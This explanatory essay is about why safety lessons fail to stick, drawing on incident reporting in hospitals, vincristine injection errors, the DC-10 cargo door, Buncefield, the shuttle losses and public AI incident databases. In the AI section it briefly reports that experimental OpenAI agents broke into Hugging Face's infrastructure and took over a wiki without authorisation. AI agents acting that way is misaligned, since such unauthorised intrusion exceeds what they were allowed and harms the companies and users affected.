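That comparison would test the best-known explanation for the disappointing results. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals misunderstood what they were copying from aviation. Early patient safety advocates liked the example of a mechanic who finds a defective orange wire in an aircraft, after which the whole industry can quickly check every aircraft of that type. But after the mechanic reports the wire, investigators still have to find out what is wrong with it, and airlines and manufacturers have to coordinate the repair. Aviation had been investigating serious accidents for decades before it added reporting systems. Health care had no such tradition, and it built the forms, categories and databases without the investigators.

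Macrae compares the result to the filing cabinets at British Airways, which in 1989 had 47 of them full of old investigations, mostly of historical interest. He contrasts the two approaches at length. These are some of the main differences:

| | Aviation and similar industries | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| What staff should report | Serious, specific or surprising events | Anything that might concern safety |
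| How many reports managers want | Few enough to review each one properly | As many as possible |
| Who receives them | An independent safety team | Often the reporter's own manager |
| What managers do with them | Investigate, then account for the improvements | Count them and chart the trend |

Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million NRLS incidents that Macrae cites. A hospital needs to know how often its patients fall, but it could count falls more accurately in other ways, and a report of an ordinary fall seldom contains anything new. Reading these reports leaves staff less time for others, such as one about an unfamiliar pump that delivered ten times the dose. Macrae also favors short reports, because early accounts are often wrong and investigators can collect the details later.

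His argument rests on experience, and nobody has tested it by comparing hospitals that follow his advice with those that don't. His article also presents aviation too favorably, since the FAA had years of warnings about unclear approach clearances before Flight 514 crashed. Other differences between aviation and health care may matter as much. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, so one repair suits all of them, but a change that works on one ward may not suit another with different patients and staff. As Perrow noted, the people who run airlines also fly on them, whereas hospital managers are seldom patients in their own hospitals.

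The studies that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed give some support to Macrae's argument. Reporting was more likely to lead to safer care in fields with precise definitions of what to report, such as blood transfusion, and changes were easier to make where clinical teams ran the reporting system themselves. In one study, most staff believed that nobody investigated the incidents they reported. England accepted the argument for an independent investigator, and one began work in 2017.

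### Forty years of warnings about vincristine

The drug vincristine stops cells from dividing, and doctors inject it into a vein to treat leukaemia and lymphoma. Some of the same patients also need other drugs injected into the fluid around the spinal cord (an intrathecal injection), sometimes on the same day. For decades, both kinds of drug came in syringes that fitted the same needles. If a doctor picks up the wrong syringe and injects vincristine into the spinal fluid, it irreversibly damages the nervous system and nearly always kills the patient, often after days or weeks of pain.

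Doctors had early reason to expect that vincristine could kill if injected into the spinal fluid. According to Noble and Donaldson, in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, by the time researchers reviewed the drug in 1963, a dog had died after an injection into the fluid at the base of its skull. The first known human victim, a young leukaemia patient, died in 1968, three days after the injection. Many more cases followed despite many warnings.

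| Year | Warning or precaution | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Doctors publish the death of a five-year-old American boy and recommend safer practice | Doctors report another death in 1980 |
| 1991 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends better labels | A six-year-old in the US suffers permanent nerve damage in 1995 |
| 1998 and 2000 | The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, sends out alerts | Two more US deaths come to light, in 2003 and 2005 |
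| 2000 | A British government report on learning from errors uses vincristine as a case study | Wayne Jowett, aged 18, dies in Nottingham in 2001 |
| 2001 | British hospitals receive strict new procedures | In 2004 every hospital claims to follow them, but an independent review finds that only half do |

The later cases don't prove that the warnings did nothing, because the use of vincristine was also growing and more patients might have died without them. But a precaution against such a rare error can easily seem more effective than it is. In 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that the new American labels had eliminated the error in the United States since 1991, and the six-year-old was injured a year later. A country that averages one case every two years has a 22% chance of going three years without one by luck alone.

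Jowett's death led to the kind of investigation that Macrae recommends. An accident investigator from outside medicine found more than 40 weaknesses in the hospital's system. In 2010, Noble and Donaldson listed Jowett as the last British patient to die from this error, so the investigation and the new procedures may well have helped. But half the hospitals were still not following those procedures three years later, and their own reports would not have revealed this. Prosecutors had also charged Jowett's supervising doctor with manslaughter, as they had two other doctors in 1991, which gave anyone who made the same mistake a strong reason to keep quiet.

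Hospitals therefore had the early steps of the learning loop in place for decades. Doctors had reported the deaths, explained how the syringes got mixed up, and published sensible advice. But the advice mostly relied on busy people reading a label or following a procedure correctly every time, and any hospital could ignore it.

### Making the wrong injection harder to give

A minibag is a small bag of fluid in which a pharmacist dilutes the vincristine before it goes to the ward. The fluid runs into a vein through a drip, and it would be nearly impossible to give a whole bag through a spinal needle. The bag also looks nothing like the syringe for the spinal injection, so doctors are less likely to confuse the two. WHO recommended minibags in 2007, after a patient in Hong Kong died.

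Hospitals were slow to adopt minibags. Only a quarter of the 418 people who answered an ISMP survey in December 2005 used them. In a 2021 survey, 94% of hospitals said they always did, according to the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals. The British review of 2004 is a reason to be careful with hospitals' descriptions of their own compliance. In January 2021 the FDA (2021) announced it was working with manufacturers to remove the instructions for preparing the drug in a syringe from its labels. The Joint Commission adds that many hospitals outside the United States still lag.

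The evidence that minibags work is good but indirect. ECRI's *Due to ISMP advocacy vincristine labeling and packaging changed* puts the known deaths from syringes at more than 140 and reports no wrong-route errors with minibags. Many of those deaths happened before hospitals used minibags, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. Only errors that happen while both methods are in use can show which is safer. Suppose a quarter of all doses come in minibags. If minibags were no safer than syringes, the chance that 11 errors in a row would all involve syringes is 0.75^11, or about 4%. A dozen or so errors, all with syringes, would therefore be fairly strong evidence, provided that doctors reported errors with minibags as readily as those with syringes. The result is also easier to believe because a minibag is physically difficult to give by the wrong route.

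Another solution is to make spinal needles that don't fit ordinary syringes. WHO called for such a "lock and key" design, but manufacturers were reluctant to invest in a product they saw little demand for. Noble and Donaldson report that Japan changed the connectors on its syringes in less than a year after a patient died, while a British plan to replace the standard connectors made slow progress. An international standard for spinal connectors followed in 2016. With these connectors, unlike with minibags, a pharmacist could still put vincristine into a spinal syringe by mistake. But the connectors can also prevent errors with many other drugs. Their separate effect on vincristine deaths would be very hard to measure, since such deaths are rare and many hospitals now use minibags.

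Neither change protects against every way vincristine can reach the spine. In 2007, vincristine contaminated two drugs at a Shanghai factory that doctors normally inject into the spine. Noble and Donaldson report that 193 patients in China received it this way, more than three times the 58 cases then known from the previous four decades. The doctors had given the right syringe by the right route, so in the terms used earlier for recurrence, the hazard had returned through a different fault.

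Cases may still be occurring in hospitals too. In March 2026 a children's hospital near Tokyo announced that it had found vincristine in the spinal fluid of three leukaemia patients who had received chemotherapy injections in 2025. One had died and two were unconscious, according to The Straits Times' *1 dead, 2 in critical condition after possible chemo errors*. Japan Today's *1 dead, 2 critical after possible chemo errors at Saitama children's hospital* reported that the hospital kept the drug in a locked room and had not ruled out a crime, so this was not necessarily the old mistake.

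### The defence of reporting

The vincristine case also supports keeping shared records. Most hospitals will never see this error, and one that does will probably see it only once, so its staff might reasonably conclude that one doctor had been careless. Only someone who compares cases from many hospitals can see that careful doctors in different countries keep making the same mistake with the same kind of syringe. However, official systems will miss some cases. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* gives a worldwide total of 120 cases, including some from legal claims and news reports, and notes that the true number is unknown.

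Defenders of reporting accept much of Macrae's criticism. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to him, agrees that collecting more reports should not be a goal in itself. The researchers who wrote it had analysed more than 50,000 written incident reports from general practice and other primary care, and they think hospitals and clinics should ask particular groups of staff for particular kinds of report. Goekcimen and colleagues similarly consider these systems good for uncovering unknown hazards but unreliable for counting known ones. A hospital that took this advice would judge its reporting system by the hazards found and fixed, and would stop treating a rise in reports as a success.

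Reporting has its clearest results when reports go to someone with the power to act. Stavropoulou and colleagues describe a study of suspected side effects reported to the FDA between 1969 and 2002. Over that period, 75 drugs left the American market because of safety concerns. The FDA also had other evidence about many of these drugs, so the withdrawals can't all be attributed to the reports alone. But a doctor who saw one patient with liver failure could not have known that the drug was responsible, or withdrawn it from sale. In Australia, reports of liver damage from the antibiotic flucloxacillin led to warnings, and doctors then prescribed it much less.

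There is some disagreement over who should act on incident reports. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an argument that reporting should concentrate on local learning, because national systems receive more reports than they can handle. Stavropoulou and colleagues also favour systems that clinical teams own and run. Local control makes sense for falls on a ward, where the nurses know which patients get up at night and can move a bed or a handrail. It would not have been enough for vincristine, because a ward team could insist on minibags for its own patients but could not redesign a spinal needle or change the instructions on the drug's label.

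## Why do known failures return, and what makes a lesson last?

Doctors went on injecting vincristine into the spine for decades after others had published warnings about it, and other industries have also repeated failures they understood well. In three cases, official investigators recorded enough detail to show where learning failed. The DC-10 cargo door failed twice because of the same fault, petrol clouds exploded at other firms' depots after Buncefield, and NASA lost two space shuttles to different faults, with a similar organisational pattern behind both.

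### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 was climbing away from Detroit when its rear cargo door blew off near Windsor, Ontario. The door opened outwards, so only its latches held it against the air pressure inside. After the latches closed, a worker would pull down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and shut a small vent in the door. If the latches had not closed, the handle should not have gone down, and the open vent should have stopped pressure from building up in the aircraft.

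That day the latch motor stopped short because its voltage was low, and the worker forced the handle down with his knee. The NTSB's *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas* (1972) puts the force needed at about 120 pounds. Forcing the handle bent part of the mechanism, which turned off the cockpit warning light. When the door came off, the cargo hold lost pressure before the cabin above it, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the cables that controlled the tail. The crew landed safely with a jammed rudder, and eleven people had minor injuries.

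The early steps of the learning loop worked well. Less than four weeks after the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA for two changes in *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). It wanted a lock that physically prevented the handle and vent from reaching their closed positions unless the pins were fully engaged, and vents in the cabin floor so that losing a door would not collapse the floor.

The trouble started when these changes had to be carried out. The FAA had drafted an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey, but agreed to let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, issue service bulletins instead. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls this a "gentleman's agreement" and adds that FAA inspectors knew a cargo hatch had blown off during tests in 1970. Applegate, an engineer at the DC-10 subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo predicting the loss of aircraft unless the design changed.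 According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Convair's managers decided that it was not their job to tell McDonnell Douglas, which they assumed already knew.

On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off shortly after takeoff from Paris. This aircraft had more people sitting above the hold, and the collapsing floor cut the control cables. All 346 people died. One of the bulletins had specified a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. The Turkish aircraft had no plate, although the manufacturer had recorded it as fitted. Somebody had also adjusted the locking pins wrongly. French investigators found that the vent on a door in this condition would close without unusual force, so the man who shut it in Paris may have had no reason to suspect anything.

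The French commission criticised the FAA for not issuing a directive. The FAA doubts that a directive would have saved the aircraft, because the records wrongly showed the work as done. Both may be right. A directive would have made the repair more urgent, but an inspector would have had to look inside the door, not just at the paperwork, to discover that the records were wrong.

The FAA issued the directive within four days of the Paris crash. Besides the changes to the door, *AD 74-08-04* (1974) called for a crew member on each flight to be trained on the cargo doors. NTSB staff then examined several aircraft that airlines had just modified. They reported in *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) that the locking pins were hard to see through the inspection window, even with a flashlight, and that the door could still be falsely closed under the directive. McDonnell Douglas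 had published a design that prevented false closure in October 1973, more than four months before the crash. The FAA made that design compulsory on 22 March 1974.

This repair dealt with the DC-10's lock, and the FAA later ordered stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-bodied airliners. But it did not review the cargo doors of other existing airliners until 1989, after the same hazard had returned in another manufacturer's aircraft. A door blew off a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The NTSB traced the accident to a faulty switch or wiring and a weak lock. Another 747 had had a similar door failure in 1987, and the NTSB criticised both Boeing and the FAA for responding too slowly.

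### Petrol clouds after Buncefield

On 23 October 2009, nearly four years after Tank 912 overflowed at Buncefield, a tank overflowed at the Caribbean Petroleum depot in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, while a ship was unloading petrol. The vapour spread over 107 acres before it exploded, damaging about 300 homes and businesses. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, found in *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) that workers depended on an unreliable gauge on the side of the tank and calculated filling times without being able to track changes in the ship's flow. The tank had no independent high-level alarm or automatic cut-off, while Buncefield had both but neither worked on the night.

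Six days later, petrol escaped from a leaking delivery line, rather than an overfilled tank, at an Indian Oil depot near Jaipur. The leak continued for 75 minutes after the fumes had overcome two of the operators. The explosion killed 11 people. Jaipur is a repeat of Buncefield only if we define the hazard broadly, as a large escape of petrol that nobody stops. A better tank alarm would not have prevented it, and six days was too short for anyone to learn from Puerto Rico.

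Some of the lessons of Buncefield were slow to come out. A British investigation board published its final report in 2008, but it had to withhold information about the underlying causes while prosecutors prepared a criminal case. The court passed sentence in July 2010, nine months after the explosion at Caribbean Petroleum in Puerto Rico. However, the company did not need those details to know that petrol tanks could overflow and cause explosions. In 1983, workers in Newark, New Jersey, miscalculated the space left in a tank and the pumping rate. Petrol overflowed, and the explosion killed one person and injured 24. The CSB found 22 overflows and vapour explosions at petrol depots, 16 of them in the United States.

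American regulators had not turned this experience into firm requirements. Petrol depots were largely exempt from the federal rules on preventing chemical accidents, and the rules that did apply required only one layer of protection against overfilling. The CSB contrasts this with Britain, which regulates such depots as high-hazard sites. That classification alone is not enough, since Britain already used it when Buncefield exploded in 2005, and the depot's operator had filed the required safety report. Britain made a more useful change afterwards. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, regulators, companies and trade unions agreed on higher standards for every site storing large volumes of petrol, and the regulator now monitors the upgrades. A speaker at a CSB meeting suggested that the United States consider similar cooperation.

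The CSB also argues that the equipment is cheap compared with a disaster, citing a cost of $12,000 to $18,000 per tank for an automatic alarm and cut-off and damage of $1.5 billion around Buncefield. This comparison leaves out how unlikely a disaster is at any one depot. Suppose a depot with 47 tanks has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1.5 billion in damage. Its expected loss is $150,000 a year. Equipping every tank at $18,000 each would cost about $850,000, which the depot would recover in about six years if the equipment prevented nearly all of that loss. This is still a good investment for society, but less obviously so for an owner who expects insurers and neighbours to bear much of the damage.

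### Challenger and Columbia

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where the rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to seals of this kind after earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it, but NASA officials challenged the advice and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its report "An Accident Rooted in History".

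NASA redesigned the joint and did not lose another shuttle this way in the remaining 110 flights. But on 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them.

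NASA treated two unrelated problems, damage to the shuttle's rubber seals and foam hitting the shuttle, in the same way. The design did not allow for either, but both kept happening without a disaster, and managers came to see them as acceptable. A run of safe flights is weak evidence for that conclusion. If each flight had a 1% chance of ending in disaster because of foam, there would still be a 37% chance of 100 safe flights in a row.

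*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident. The board blamed years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and a habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one, and its investigators repeatedly noticed parallels with *Challenger*. Learning from *Challenger* failed when NASA had to carry out the organisational recommendations. The Rogers Commission had asked for a strong, independent safety office. NASA set up an office at its headquarters, so a checklist could have shown the recommendation as complete, but the *Columbia* board found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety work and that safety staff still depended on the programmes they oversaw for money.

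A repeated organisational pattern is harder to establish than a repeated fault. Most large organisations have tight budgets and deadlines, including many that never have a disaster, so an investigator who looks for these pressures after an accident will nearly always find them. Tolerance of unexplained damage is a narrower pattern, and people can look for it before an accident. For example, NASA could have listed every kind of damage that the shuttle's design did not allow but its managers had accepted, and the list would have included damage from foam.

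### How small losses add up

The European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA) brought together engineers and safety researchers to study why such loops break. Their *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) argues that analysing an accident is only part of learning from it, and that an organisation has not learned until it has completed every step.

Suppose each of the six steps (report, analyse, recommend, share, carry out and check) succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six succeed is 0.9^6, or 53%, so an organisation that is good at every step would still fail to complete all six almost half the time.

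The steps are probably not independent, because a company that investigates carefully is also likely to make repairs carefully. If half of all companies succeed at each step 99% of the time and the other half 81%, the average for each step is still 90%, but companies complete 61% of the loops. The weakest step matters more than this correction. If companies carry out only 30% of the repairs they should and succeed at every other step 90% of the time, they complete 18% of the loops. A perfect database that raised sharing from 90% to 100% would increase this to 20%, while doubling the share of repairs carried out would increase it to 35%.

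Checking differs from the other steps because a missed check doesn't undo a good repair. With 90% success at each of the first five steps, a lesson leads to a repair 59% of the time. If someone then checks the result, notices nine out of ten failures, and starts the process again with the same chance of success, the chance of a repair rises to 81%. In this example, adding a check raises that chance more than perfecting any one of the other steps. NTSB staff made such a check when they looked through the DC-10's inspection window, but only after the Paris crash.

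### Why organisations lose lessons

Trevor Kletz, the chemical safety pioneer, thought the main problem was that people leave. He wrote, "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." ESReDA thinks this goes too far, because an organisation can store what it has learned in equipment, design rules and written procedures. The evidence supports both views. Mines became safer after a fatal accident, but the improvement faded within about five years, as Kletz would expect in an industry with high staff turnover. But the DC-10's new lock kept working even when the people using it had never heard of the Windsor accident.

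Equipment does little to preserve a lesson if people don't know what it is for. At Buncefield, the back-up switch was missing its padlock, and people did not know what the padlock was for. The control screen also had an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. Engineers who change a design because of an accident should record the reason where the next maintenance worker will find it.

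Another common explanation is shallow analysis, which both ESReDA and Wood and colleagues complain about. An investigator who considered only the baggage handler's actions in Detroit would have recommended more training. The official investigators of the DC-10, Buncefield and the shuttles all went much further, so poor analysis does not explain why those failures returned. Shallow analysis probably matters more for small events, which get less attention. For example, the contractor who repeatedly freed the gauge on Tank 912 never found out why it stuck.

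Some lessons go unused because everyone thinks somebody else is responsible. Convair left the cargo door problem to McDonnell Douglas, and the FAA left it to McDonnell Douglas and the airlines. At Buncefield, an auditor advised in 2004 that the people managing contractors should be competent to do so, but the COMAH Competent Authority found little sign that anyone had acted on the advice.

A lesson can also be too narrow or too broad. "Fit a support plate to the DC-10's rear cargo door" is easy to check but useless to someone who designs a 747. After Buncefield, the Competent Authority advised companies to make time and resources available for safety. That advice applies everywhere, but a manager could agree with it and change nothing. In 1972 the NTSB avoided both problems by naming a dangerous condition, a door that looks locked when it isn't, and asking for a design that made this impossible.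 An engineer could apply that to any aircraft door, and an inspector could test it by pulling the handle.

Production pressure can weaken every step. When the DC-10 was new, three manufacturers were competing for a market that many people thought was too small for all of them, and a public order to repair the door could have hurt sales. The FAA gives this as background, not as a proven motive. Pressure can also come from workers. Supervisors at Buncefield sometimes worked 84 hours in a week, but they resisted the hiring of another because they would have lost overtime pay.

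ESReDA's guidelines cover most of these barriers. Their ten symptoms of a failure to learn also include poor follow-up of recommendations, not evaluating whether repairs work, and lost expertise. These are the judgements of experienced people, supported by examples. Neither ESReDA nor Wood and colleagues measured how often each barrier prevents a lesson from being learned, so a company can't tell from their work which one to tackle first.

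### Which repairs last longest?

One way to predict whether a repair will last is to ask how much it relies on someone's memory. The DC-10 door can be used to compare six kinds of repair.

| Repair | On a cargo door | What people must still remember |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A door that opens inwards, so that cabin pressure holds it shut | Very little |
| Required design change | A lock that cannot appear closed unless the pins are engaged | To fit it correctly and maintain it |
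| Inspection | A window for looking at the pins | To look before every flight |
| Procedure | A rule against forcing the handle | To follow the rule when the flight is late |
| Training | A course for ground staff | What the course taught, and to train new staff |
| Bulletin | A notice that recommends one of the changes above | To read it and do what it recommends |

The difference becomes large when people repeat a task many times. Suppose 100 aircraft each make four flights a day, so ground staff close 146,000 cargo doors a year. If they leave one door in 10,000 unlocked, about 15 doors a year will be unlocked. An inspection that catches nine out of ten still leaves one or two, while a lock that physically prevents the mistake leaves none, as long as it works.

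Removing the hazard is often impractical. An inward-opening door takes up space that airlines want for cargo, and a fuel depot has to store fuel. A planner can still reduce the harm by keeping new houses away from the depot.

How well a repair works also depends on whether it is required. The support plate was a physical change, which should put it near the top of the table, but the FAA left it to a voluntary bulletin. Many airlines fitted it anyway. A required procedure could do more good than an excellent device that half the owners never install.

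Physical devices can fail without anyone noticing. Buncefield's supervisors relied on alarms and a cut-off switch to tell them when a tank was full. In 2004, the switch on Tank 912 was out of order for about three months before anyone replaced it, and a busy tank nearby had gone at least nine months without a working one. If operators become less watchful because they trust a device that has stopped working, they may be worse off than without it. A design change therefore still depends on people remembering to test it regularly.

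This ranking rests mostly on practical reasoning, supported by examples such as vincristine minibags and ground-proximity warnings. A fair test would assign different repairs for the same fault to different sites and count how many repairs were still working five years later.

### Does accepting a recommendation prevent accidents?

The NTSB tracks its recommendations and publishes the share that recipients accept. This puts public pressure on regulators and companies, and shows which recommendations nobody has answered. But acceptance is an early step, so a high acceptance rate does not mean that an equally high share of repeat accidents will be prevented. If recipients accept 80% of recommendations and complete 90% of those, and 70% of the completed changes work, only about half of the recommendations will have any effect.

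The DC-10 shows that a quick reply to a safety recommendation can look like progress without fixing the problem. The FAA answered the NTSB's two recommendations of July 1972 one day after they were issued. In its reply, which the NTSB printed with its report on the Windsor accident, the FAA said that airlines were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the changes in two of the manufacturer's bulletins within 300 hours. It also promised to consider the floor vents, though it doubted that complete venting was feasible. The manufacturer had written both bulletins before the NTSB made its recommendations, and neither did what the NTSB had asked for. In February 1973 the NTSB wrote again to say that even partial venting would help. The aircraft that crashed in Paris a year later still had inadequate vents.

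An acceptance rate also depends on what investigators ask for. A board that recommended only leaflets would probably have a higher rate than one that recommended new floors, but it would prevent fewer deaths. Counting every recommendation equally also makes the rate a poor measure of deaths prevented, because recipients are more likely to refuse the expensive ones.

Other recommendations stay open for years. The CSB (2023) replaced its Puerto Rico recommendations to the federal workplace safety and environmental agencies in a report on a later accident at another company. The agencies had presumably not fully carried out the original recommendations, or the CSB would have had little need to replace them.

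A better tracking system would record separately whether the recipient agreed, whether it made the change, whether an inspector saw the change in place, and whether the hazard became rarer. The last takes longest to determine, and may be impossible to determine for rare accidents. But an inspector could have checked every DC-10 for the support plate within months.

### The repeats that never happened

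All these cases are seriously limited as evidence because they were chosen for this section on the basis that the failure returned. A repair that worked leaves no second accident to investigate. Suppose engineers discover 1,000 dangerous faults and fix 990 of them for good. The other ten return, and investigators write ten reports about missed warnings. If engineers had discovered only 20 faults and fixed ten, investigators would also have written ten reports. A reader of those reports could not tell whether engineers had fixed 99% of the faults or 50%.

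Much of the data on fuel tanks has a similar problem. The CSB cites a study of 242 published tank accidents in which 87% of the 15 overfills led to a fire or explosion. Overflows that workers clean up without a fire seldom get into published reports, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that an overflowing tank nearly always catches fire.

It is just as easy to be too optimistic about a reform, because a few years without a repeat accident afterward may be luck, as they may have been after the new vincristine labels.

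Cases of recurrence are still useful for finding out how learning fails. The Turkish DC-10 case shows that a maintenance record can list a repair nobody made, which is reason enough for inspectors to check the part as well as the record. To find out how often learning fails, researchers would have to start from warnings instead of accidents. They could take a random sample of one year's safety bulletins and directives and examine the equipment two or three years later. This would count the lessons people had applied as well as those they had not, without waiting for another accident.

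A company can do something similar on a small scale. ESReDA suggests that the company's staff take a major accident from the site's past, list the smaller events that could have preceded it, and ask whether any of them has happened in the past year. At a fuel depot, they might ask how often a gauge has stuck. The supervisors would probably know, even if the defect log did not show it.

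## Can AI incident databases stop AI failures from repeating?

The best-known public records of AI failures are mostly news reports sorted by editors or software. People outside an AI company usually have to rely on the news to learn about its failures, whereas supervisors at a fuel depot can see that a gauge sticks.

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on one of these records, the AI Incident Database, in late 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies were repeating the same mistakes because the industry had no collective memory, and that commercial aviation owed much of its safety to having one. In one of his examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos,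 and adds requirements to keep such material out of her product.

### From a news story to an incident number

The AI Incident Database defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, have editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The definition covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, as well as malfunctions. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors record one if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database therefore leaves out many of the cases that would show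 which safeguards work.

Anyone can submit an article. An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, adds the article to it as another report. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident number and writes a short description with the date, the alleged developer, the organisation or person that used the system, and whoever was harmed. The editors do not judge whether the allegations are true. They match articles to incidents by hand, although *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents software that ranks existing incidents by similarity to a new article.

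A danger that has not yet led to a known event goes into a separate category called issues. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), partly because they had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but no known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian.

The database's incident numbers reached 1,618 at the end of July 2026, after editors added 148 incidents in three months, and have since passed 1,780. Editors have to decide where one event ends and another begins, so the total is not a count of failures. In 2020, Incident 3 held 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The same fault had killed 346 people in less than five months, but the database counted the two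 crashes as one incident.

### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger record with far less human editing. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the titles and summaries. An OECD "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so it is closer to a near miss than to what an engineer would call a hazard. The OECD does not check the news reports independently.

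By mid-September 2026 the OECD's monitor held about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference is that the monitor counts some events more than once. In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The AI Incident Database grouped its reports on the break-in under one number, 1604. The monitor created at least seven entries, from *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) on 20 July to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) on 6 September, though the last also covers something new.

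The OECD warns that its monitor is likely to count articles published more than four days after an event as separate events. But the second entry appeared only a day after the first, just after OpenAI had admitted responsibility and the story looked different. A failure that stays in the news will therefore tend to get more entries than one that reporters stop covering. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor as evidence about news coverage.

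### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Editors of the AI Incident Database usually know only what journalists found out, and have no wreckage or flight recorder to examine. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports on self-driving vehicles often lack technical details that would distinguish one accident from another. The database had at least 41 entries on Tesla crashes by March 2025, but readers often couldn't tell whether the same fault had recurred or several different faults had each caused a few crashes.

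Researchers have tried to add causes to incident records afterwards. In one scheme, experts record what a system was for, what methods it used and how it failed, and mark each answer as known or likely. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, this had been done for 188 of more than 750 incidents. Marking uncertain answers is sensible, but an engineer can't redesign a product with much confidence based on an expert's guess about a news story.

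News coverage also distorts which failures seem common. Journalists prefer surprising events to routine ones and seldom hear about near misses. Database editors then add their own preferences, as Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup*. He noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added that quarter concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. His search preserved cases that most readers would never have found, but they can't be used to judge whether Kosovo has more AI fraud or disinformation than its neighbours.

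Incident counts are also hard to turn into rates. An aviation analyst can divide accidents by departures, but outsiders seldom know how many conversations a chatbot has had or how many went badly. The OECD publishes incidents as a share of all AI news and says this share has fallen. It would fall if AI became safer, but also if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits.

AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. Aloha Airlines' Boeing 737s had the same kind of riveted skin for decades, so a warning about one applied to the others for years. A chatbot can keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it several times. In mid-2026, the database added an entry on earthquake warnings that Google's Android system failed to send in February 2023. Engineers can use the entry as a reminder of what to look for, but they can't learn from it whether the current system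 has the same weakness.

This makes learning easier in one respect, because an engineer can put the same question to a new chatbot 3,000 times in an afternoon, while nobody can fly the same approach to Dulles that often. If the old version gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries and the new one gives none in 3,000, she can be 95% confident that the problem has become rarer. A developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers can then send the repair to every user at once, without relying on mechanics to fit a part. But the test requires the original question and the settings, which news stories seldom include.

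Some repeated failures are easy to understand without technical detail. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and newspapers around the world reported it. At least nine of the incidents added between May and July 2026 involve courts and legal errors reportedly made by AI, most of them false citations or quotations. The lawyers used products from several companies. Far more lawyers now use AI, so we can't tell from the number of cases whether they have become more careful. But a lack of warnings probably isn't the main problem. A warning to check citations has the same weakness as a bulletin about a cargo door. Software that checked each citation against a database of real cases before a court accepted the brief would be a stronger fix.

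### Has a developer changed a system because of an entry?

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what developers did after the incidents in the database. Editors had tagged 163 of 4,743 reports on 962 incidents as responses, a label meant for official public statements from whoever built or used the system. Only five met that definition. The others were mostly quotations journalists had obtained from spokespeople, or reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians. In those five, the organisations promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. No developer appeared to have submitted a response directly.

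Some organisations did change their practices. Detroit's police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Google said it was working on its Gemini chatbot after the chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. But the lawsuit and worldwide ridicule are enough to explain these changes, and Richards and colleagues give no example of a database entry prompting a fix. They conclude that the database has fallen short of its original aim and is more useful for studying who takes responsibility after a failure.

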